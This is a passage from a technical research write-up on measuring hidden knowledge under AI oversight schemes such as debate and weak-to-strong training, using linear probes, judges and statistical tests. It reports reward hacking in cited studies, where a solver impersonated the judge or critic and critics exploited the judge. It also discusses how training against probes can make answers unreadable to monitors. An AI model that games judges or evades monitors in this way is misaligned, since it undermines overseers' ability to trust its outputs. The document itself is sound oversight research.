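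The researchers then gave the programming transcripts from one pairing, with Qwen3.5-122B as the debater, to a stronger judge:

| What the judge reads | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one alone, but no better after a debate. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore fell from 14 points to about 3, even though the debaters and their arguments were the same. Removing some sceptical instructions from the weaker judge's prompt also halved the lead, to 7.3 points. The benefit of a debate depends heavily on how well the judge does without it, so a small benefit is no evidence that the debaters withheld anything.

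Both judges stop near 0.84, about the critic's own level. If a probe on the critic also scored 0.84, there would be no evidence that the critic encodes more than its answers reveal. If the probe scored 0.92, better questions or training might elicit more from the same critic.

The probe and the direct question would have to involve the same task. The models in this study solved 60–74% of the problems but classified 76–91% of solutions correctly. Comparing a probe's accuracy at classifying solutions with the share of problems the model can solve would produce a gap of many points because checking a solution differs from solving a problem.

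Model judges may also be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. If that conclusion holds more widely, experiments with weak model judges will overestimate how much knowledge a debate fails to convey to people.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Kenton and colleagues had a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solve competition-style mathematics problems and, in a second role, criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. In a baseline without a critic, the judge read only the solution.

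| Measure | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Model trained on verdicts without a critic, at its peak | 72.6% |
| Model trained on verdicts after debate, at its peak | 74.7% |
| Model trained on true answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. They measure the gap from the baseline's peak, whereas the weak-to-strong experiments measure it from the supervisor's own accuracy. If the gap is measured from the judge's accuracy of 66.7%, debate recovers 76% of it and the baseline recovers 56%. Both calculations describe the same result, so the share recovered needs to be reported with its reference points.

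The difference after the peak mattered more. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This depended on limiting critiques to 150 words, because critics without a limit wrote at length and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

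Falling accuracy could mean that the solver still worked out the right answers but wrote something else, or that it no longer worked them out. A probe fitted at several points in training could help tell which happened. It would have to read the activations after the solver's private reasoning.

One experiment in the same study comes close to measuring knowledge that the critic has but does not convey to the judge. The researchers froze the solver and trained the critic with true labels, using two different rewards. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. They take the critic's success at classification as proof of latent ability, but training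 on true labels may have taught the critic some of that ability. The two rewards are not on a common scale, so subtracting one from the other would not give $D - J$.

In this kind of training, the debater is also the model that learns from the verdicts, so $D$ and $T$ differ only in the prompt and the stage of training. The solver's answers change too, so the judge sees a different mix of right and wrong solutions at each stage, and its accuracy can change even if its judgement gets no better or worse. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which depends less on the mix. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. An experimenter could also have the judge assess the same solutions at every stage.

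### Matching the probe to the debater

When debaters have a text that the judge cannot see, the probe must read activations from a prompt that contains the text. Otherwise, it would measure how well the model can guess the answer from the question. The prompts for the direct question and for the model trained on the judge's verdicts must include the text too. $P - J$ then reflects both the judge's lack of access to the text and any failure of the debate. Testing a judge who can read the text shows how much of the gap comes from the lack of access.

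The rest of the prompt also has to match. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to statements with and without a preceding request to judge their correctness, and the request changed the probes' geometry. The simplest rule is to measure $P$ and $D$ on the same neutral prompt, before assigning the model a side.

A probe that reads the model while it argues instead tests whether the truth remains readable during advocacy. Evidence from role-play is encouraging. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted models to speak as historical figures and applied truth probes to claims that those figures would have accepted. The prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on their internal representation of truth.

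*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight linear probes on three models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed, particularly when the true and the false answer both followed the same character prompt. Several tracked whether an answer obeyed instructions or was likely in context. In a debate, a speech for the assigned side obeys instructions even when that side is wrong, so such a probe could score the assigned answer as true. To prevent this, the experimenter should assign each answer equally often and score both answers under each assignment.

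The timing of the direct question also matters, because a debater that has read its opponent's speeches may answer differently. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) questioned agents privately after group discussions. Of the false answers, 86.4% stayed false when the researchers asked for the agent's own answer instead, and 9.1% became true. Activations recorded after the speeches are no easier to interpret. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, and agents that gave in still represented a fact needed for their original answer, such as the country in a question about its capital. This happened even when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer, so the model could have recomputed the fact from the question. Finding the fact in the activations therefore does not show that the agent kept its original view.

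Debate training adds another difficulty because it changes the activations between measurements. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear mapping between old and new activations, plus a constant shift, restored accuracy in all nine cases, so the information was still present but arranged differently. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a milder case where probes kept working after the representation had rotated.

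The experimenter should fit a new probe at each stage and also run the original one unchanged. If only the original probe fails, the representation has moved, and if both fail, the answer has become harder to read linearly. A new probe's accuracy can also rise for reasons other than the model's knowledge. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that training five models on wrong answers raised the AUROC of probes that separate honest from dishonest conditions by 0.16 to 0.28, but cautions that this increase alone does not prove a stronger representation of honesty.

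### An experiment to measure the whole chain

As of October 2026, no published study appears to fit probes to debate-trained models and report all five accuracies. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) separates what agents say from the answers they hold and the probabilities behind those answers, but it infers the held answers and probabilities from outputs. *Silent Dissent* analyzes activations, but its agents have scripted peers and no judge to persuade.

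The design that Arnesen and colleagues used is a good starting point, because it needs only a small open model as the debater and the questions have known answers. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Divide the stories into four groups, for training debaters, fitting probes, producing verdicts and testing. Keep all questions about one story together.
2. Train the debaters by self-play and save copies before, during and after training. Train consultants for the same number of steps as a comparison.
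3. Give each saved copy the story, the question and one candidate answer in a neutral prompt. Record its judgement for $D$ and its activations for $P$. Fit a new probe and apply the original one.
4. Repeat the measurement with an assigned side, testing both answers under both assignments.
5. Run debates on the test questions, swapping sides and speaking order. Record the judge's accuracy after the debate, alone, and with the story.
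6. Fine-tune one fresh copy of the original model on the verdicts and another on true labels. Test both with the story in the prompt. The first gives $T$ and the second the fine-tuned ceiling.

Using a fresh copy in the last step separates what the verdicts teach from what the debaters learned by debating. Changes over the course of debate training would then point to different causes:

| Change during training | Likely explanation |
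|---|---|
| $J$ rises, $D$ and $P$ stay level | The debaters convey more of what they already report |
| $D$ rises, $P$ stays level | The model reports more of what a probe could already read |
| $P$, $D$ and $J$ all rise | The model understands the stories better |
| $J$ falls, $D$ stays level | The debaters have learned to exploit the judge |
| $P$ falls with a new probe, $D$ stays level | The answer is in a form that a linear probe reads less well |

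The test needs a fairly large set of questions. If only one of the probe and the direct answer is correct on 15% of questions, and their accuracies differ by 3 points, 1,000 independent questions give a standard error of about 1.2 points. With 300 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, too large to detect such a gap reliably. Questions about the same story are not independent, so the standard error should be estimated by resampling whole stories.

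The experiment also needs a case in which the model is known to withhold the answer. Kenton and colleagues created one by instructing the solver to give wrong final answers. The solver's accuracy started far lower, but training on the judge's verdicts raised it to a similar peak. In the proposed experiment, the same instruction should lower $D$ sharply while $P$ stays high. If $P$ falls just as far, the probe's output probably reflects the instruction, and a small probe gap elsewhere in the chain would not be evidence that the debaters report what they know.

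## Reading the result: a worked example

In the logic task of *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Qwen3-4B answered 93.2% of 1,200 trials correctly, and a linear probe on its activations classified 95.0% correctly. The probe gap is 1.8 points, or 22 trials. Very different patterns of error could produce these averages. The probe might be right on every trial the model gets right and on 22 others, or it might be right on all 82 trials the model gets wrong and wrong on 60 that the model gets right.

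The paper also reports that the probe was right on 63.4% of the model's errors, which is enough to reconstruct the full count. Asterisks mark figures calculated from the reported ones.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 1,088* | 52* | 1,140* |
| Probe wrong | 30* | 30* | 60* |
| Total | 1,118* | 82 | 1,200 |

The probe was right and the model's output wrong on 4.3% of trials, and the reverse was true on 2.5%. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would correct 52 errors and introduce 30.

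When the gap is very wide, the averages leave less doubt. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked a model yes/no questions about cause and effect whose right answers contradict common sense. A probe was about 97% accurate, and the model's answers were about 50% accurate. So only the model's answer was right on at most about 3% of questions, and only the probe was right on at least about 47%.

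### How many probe-only answers to expect by chance

When the probe and the model disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, so even a useless probe will be right on some of the model's errors. The table compares the observed counts with what three hypothetical probes would produce on average.

| Probe | Only the probe right | Only the output right |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 52 | 30 |
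| Tosses a coin | 41 | 559 |
| Copies the model, with 82 answers changed at random | 6 | 76 |
| Is 95% accurate, independently of the model | 78 | 56 |

The real probe does much better than a noisy copy of the model's answers. The probe and the model are both wrong on 30 trials, compared with about 4 expected if their errors were independent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of image classifiers and people, measures this overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. Here kappa is about 0.39. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa cannot be high when two accuracies differ substantially, so a low kappa means little when the probe's accuracy is far from the model's.

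The probe was right on 52 of the 82 conclusions that the model got wrong. A coin would average 41, and would land that far from 41 in either direction only about 2% of the time. But Qwen3-4B answered YES 618 times although only 600 conclusions were valid, so 50 of its errors were false YES answers and 32 were false NO answers. A probe that always answered NO would therefore have been right on 50 of the 82, almost as many as the real probe. The paper also reports that the probe's AUROC on these errors was 0.771. A fixed answer would score 0.5, so the probe did separate valid from invalid conclusions where the model had failed.

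### Testing the difference

The probe and the model judged the same trials, so the test should use the pairs. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard choice for comparing two classifiers on paired data. It ignores the trials on which both are right or both wrong, and tests whether the remaining ones favour each side equally often. If $b$ is the number right only in the probe and $c$ the number right only in the output,

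$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(52-30)^2}{82} \approx 5.9$$

If the trials are independent, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015. When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test treats each one as a coin toss. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

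A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the gap could be. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the per-question differences. For this gap, the standard error is 0.75 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3. If we treated the two accuracies as separate samples, the standard error would be 0.96 points and the interval would include zero.

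These calculations still assume independent trials, but the 1,200 trials use only 30 patterns of proof. A probe that handles one pattern well will tend to do so in all 40 trials of that pattern. Miller gives a formula that corrects the standard error for such clusters. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error. In the logic task, an average correlation of only 0.014 between the differences for two trials of the same pattern would widen the interval enough to include zero.

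The bootstrap gives an interval without the formula. The experimenter draws 30 proof patterns at random with replacement, keeps all the trials of each pattern drawn, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps form the interval. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* used this method for the difference in AUROC between the probe and the output margin, and the 4B model's interval ran from 0.001 to 0.019. Many evaluations seem to omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

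The experimenter also needs to plan the size of the test. With disagreement on 7% of trials, they would need about 1,600 independent trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-point gap. Card and colleagues warn that when a test is too small, the differences that reach significance tend to be exaggerated.

### The model's errors as evidence

High average probe accuracy is weak evidence of latent knowledge because most of the probe's successes are on questions the model already answers correctly. In the logic task, these account for 1,088 of 1,140 successes. A probe that reproduced the model's answers would also have a high average, but it would fail on every question the model gets wrong. Accuracy on those questions measures how often the probe recovers the right answer from the activations when the model doesn't output it.

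A probe's AUROC can be much lower among wrong answers than over all questions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes predicted whether a model would give at least one correct answer in six attempts. The AUROC for the Qwen model was 0.877 over all questions. Among wrong answers only, the AUROCs for all three models tested were between 0.61 and 0.64, partly because one of the groups compared was small.

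*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses probe accuracy on the model's errors as its main measure. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words and added 64 random tokens, and the model had to give the word paired with one of the nouns. With eight possible answers, a probe that disagrees with the model's wrong answer can easily be wrong too, and guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. On the errors of 14 open models, the probes beat guessing by an average of 19.6 percentage points. When the researchers changed only which noun the model was asked about, the probes' answers tended to change accordingly, so the probes were not just detecting which words were present.

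The researchers decided in advance not to report this measure for models with fewer than 30 expected errors. This excluded two models, including Qwen2.5-14B, which made about 4 errors in 200 trials. Because strong students make few errors, testing them this way requires many questions or hard ones.

They also tested whether the models could use the information the probes detected. Without using the true labels, they shifted each model's activations towards the probe's answer whenever that answer differed from the model's output. Accuracy rose on all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average, and shifts of the same size in random directions corrected fewer errors. But the intervention also made between 3% and 36% of the correct answers wrong. In a separate replication with fixed settings on four small models, it corrected at most 19% of errors.

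### Kinds of disagreement

The two-by-two count treats a narrow miss and a confident mistake alike. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, also took confidence into account. They compared linear probes with the probabilities that GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older language models, gave to possible answers, and described three kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation:** the output is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain.
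- **"Deception":** the output is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept this term from earlier work and do not claim that the models intend to deceive.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions based on web searches), SciQ (science questions, here with one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (true and false factual claims).

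| Questions and model | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate than the output in all six cases, but on BoolQ and SciQ the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Confident contradictions were rare on both datasets. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many probe errors. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

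The CREAK result calls for caution because the models' outputs were barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and think a better prompt could change the results, especially on CREAK. The probes were also trained on many labelled examples, while the models were given none. Fitting a threshold to GPT-J's outputs would show how much of its 20-point gap came from a preference for "true" or "false".

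The probes did not account for all of the models' ability. In four of the six cases, averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's output probabilities gave higher accuracy than the probe alone. Liu and colleagues infer that some information must be in nonlinear form, but the gain could also arise because the probe used activations from after the answer, while the output probabilities came from activations before it. GPT2-XL fine-tuned on true answers also beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was 1.7 points better on BoolQ.

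### One experiment from raw accuracies to a conclusion

In this invented weak-to-strong experiment, a small model labels yes/no science questions, and a larger model trains on those labels. The test set has 2,000 questions, four on each of 500 passages, and the correct answer is YES for half of the questions. The experimenters use separate passages to fit the probes and the threshold.

| Measurement | Correct answers | Accuracy |
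|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier, true labels | 1,220 | 61% |
| Weak supervisor | 1,280 | 64% |
| Student, forced choice | 1,420 | 71% |
| Student, fitted threshold | 1,500 | 75% |
| Probe on the student | 1,560 | 78% |
| Probe on the original model | 1,580 | 79% |
| Fine-tuned ceiling | 1,680 | 84% |

The student's ordinary answers give a PGR of 7/20, or 0.35, and a trained-model gap of 7 points. The student answers YES to 62% of the questions, so 410 of its 580 errors are false YES answers. A probe that always answered NO would be right on 71% of the 580 errors. The experimenters therefore correct the threshold before comparing individual answers.

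With the fitted threshold, the PGR rises to 0.55 and the gap shrinks to 3 points. If $S_\tau$ is the student's accuracy with that threshold, the student's distance from the ceiling has three parts:

$$C - S = (S_\tau - S) + (P_1 - S_\tau) + (C - P_1)$$

Of the 13 points, 4 come from the threshold, 3 are what the probe adds to the corrected answers, and 6 are the ceiling's lead over the probe.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
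|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 1,260 | 300 | 1,560 |
| Probe wrong | 240 | 200 | 440 |
| Total | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |

The student's remaining errors are split evenly between false YES and false NO answers, so always giving the same answer would be right on half of these questions. The probe is right on 60% of them and the text-only classifier on 47%. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap is 0.7 to 5.3 points if all questions are independent. Resampling whole passages gives a wider interval of 0.3 to 5.7 points.

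The probe on the original model is only 1 point better than the probe on the student. If those two probes disagree on 12% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so there is no clear evidence that weak training made the answers harder to read. The experimenters could then write:

The student answered 71% of questions correctly, and correcting its preference for YES raised this to 75%. A linear probe on its activations scored 78%, which is 3 points higher (95% interval 0.3 to 5.7). On the questions the student still got wrong after the correction, the probe was right 60% of the time, while a classifier given only the text was right 47% of the time. The student's activations therefore contain some information about the right answers that is missing from its output. A copy of the model fine-tuned on true labels scored 84%. We cannot tell whether its 6-point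 lead over the probe comes from knowledge that a linear probe misses or from new learning from the labels.

A true-label probe on the supervisor's activations and a trial of the same procedure on a model with planted errors would strengthen this conclusion.

### Common patterns

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The probe scores below the output | The probe is too weak to serve as a ceiling | More labels, other layers, or a probe at the answer position |
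| A fitted threshold closes the gap | The output ranks answers well but favours one of them | Correct the threshold or the prompt, and look for the bias before training |
| The text baseline matches the probe | The labels may have taught the probe to use cues in the questions | Remove the cues and test on the model's errors |
| The gap survives both checks, and the probe beats guessing on the errors | The activations contain information that the output does not express | Shift the activations, or try better supervision |
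| Zero gap, with both scores near the fine-tuned ceiling | The output expresses about as much as the probe can read | Test the procedure on planted errors |
| Zero gap, with both scores near chance | The knowledge is absent or not linearly decodable | Compare with fine-tuning and with answers after reasoning |
| Zero gap, with many disagreements | The probe and the output succeed on different questions | Combine them and see whether accuracy rises |

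Text cues can account for much of a probe's score. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, which tested probes as monitors for unwanted behaviour, removing text that gave the behaviour away lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. Another model's activations provide a stronger baseline than word counts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to predict how a 70-billion-parameter model would respond to a prompt, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 using activations from an unrelated 1-billion-parameter model, so at least part of the signal was in the prompts. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes on a model's own activations consistently outperformed probes on other models' activations for factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics.

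When the probe and the output both score near chance, the fine-tuned ceiling can help explain why. Suppose the probe scores 56% and the output 55%. A ceiling of 57% would suggest that the model lacks the knowledge, or at least that ordinary fine-tuning can't elicit it. If the ceiling were 82%, either the model already had the knowledge in nonlinear form or it learned the task from the true labels. The first explanation is more likely if accuracy jumps after a few dozen labels, because so few examples are unlikely to teach the model the subject.

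### Comparing two oversight schemes

Now suppose the experimenters train a second copy of the original model under a different scheme, B, and call the first scheme A. Both students use fitted thresholds.

| Measurement | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 75% | 74% |
| New probe on the student | 78% | 75% |
| Trained-model gap | 3 points | 1 point |
| Original-model gap (probe at 79%) | 4 points | 5 points |
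| Fine-tuning gap (ceiling at 84%) | 9 points | 10 points |

Scheme B looks better when judged by the trained-model gap, even though its student is less accurate. Its gap is smaller because the probe's accuracy fell 4 points during training, compared with 1 point under scheme A.

Both schemes share the same original model and fine-tuned ceiling, so they differ in the original-model gap and the fine-tuning gap only by the difference between their students' accuracies. A paired test of the students' answers is therefore enough to rank the schemes. The new probes help explain the ranking. Their results suggest that scheme B made the right answers harder for a probe to read, though a difference this small would need to recur over several training runs to be convincing.

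To test whether the trained-model gaps differ, the experimenters can calculate for each question $i$

$$g_i = (p_i^A - s_i^A) - (p_i^B - s_i^B)$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the probe is right on the question and 0 if it is wrong, and $s_i$ does the same for the student. The average of $g_i$ is the difference between the gaps, here 2 points, and resampling whole passages gives its interval.

The probes' accuracy on errors is harder to compare because the two students fail on different questions. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of models that act in repeated steps, makes the same point about any rate limited to cases with a particular outcome, and interprets such rates alongside the full counts on identical cases. Suppose the students share 400 errors, on which the probe for scheme A is right 230 times and the probe for scheme B 190 times. Comparing these counts holds the questions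 constant, unlike comparing the rates over all 500 and 520 errors.

### When training targets the gap

Once developers train a model to reduce its probe gap, a small gap is no longer independent evidence of good oversight. For example, they could reward the student under scheme A for agreeing with its probe. If it learned to agree on every question, the gap would be zero and the student's accuracy would rise from 75% to 78%, because it would correct 300 errors and make 240 new ones. But the gap would also be zero if the probe were only 60% accurate.

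Fitting a new probe after each round of training prevents simple copying, but the gap can still close without any improvement in the student. Training could make the right answers harder to read until the probe's accuracy also fell to 75%.

Selecting the student with the smallest measured gap has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the developers train 20 students, each with a true gap of 3 points, and measure each gap independently, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The smallest measured gap would be about 0.8 points on average. Reporting that gap would make the oversight look nearly perfect.

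The final measurement should use questions, labels and probes that were not used in training or selection. New questions remove the selection effect, and a new probe can reveal a student that has merely copied the old one. Neither helps if training has encoded the right answers in a form that no linear probe can read, so the developers also need to measure the student's accuracy against true labels and compare it with the fine-tuned ceiling.
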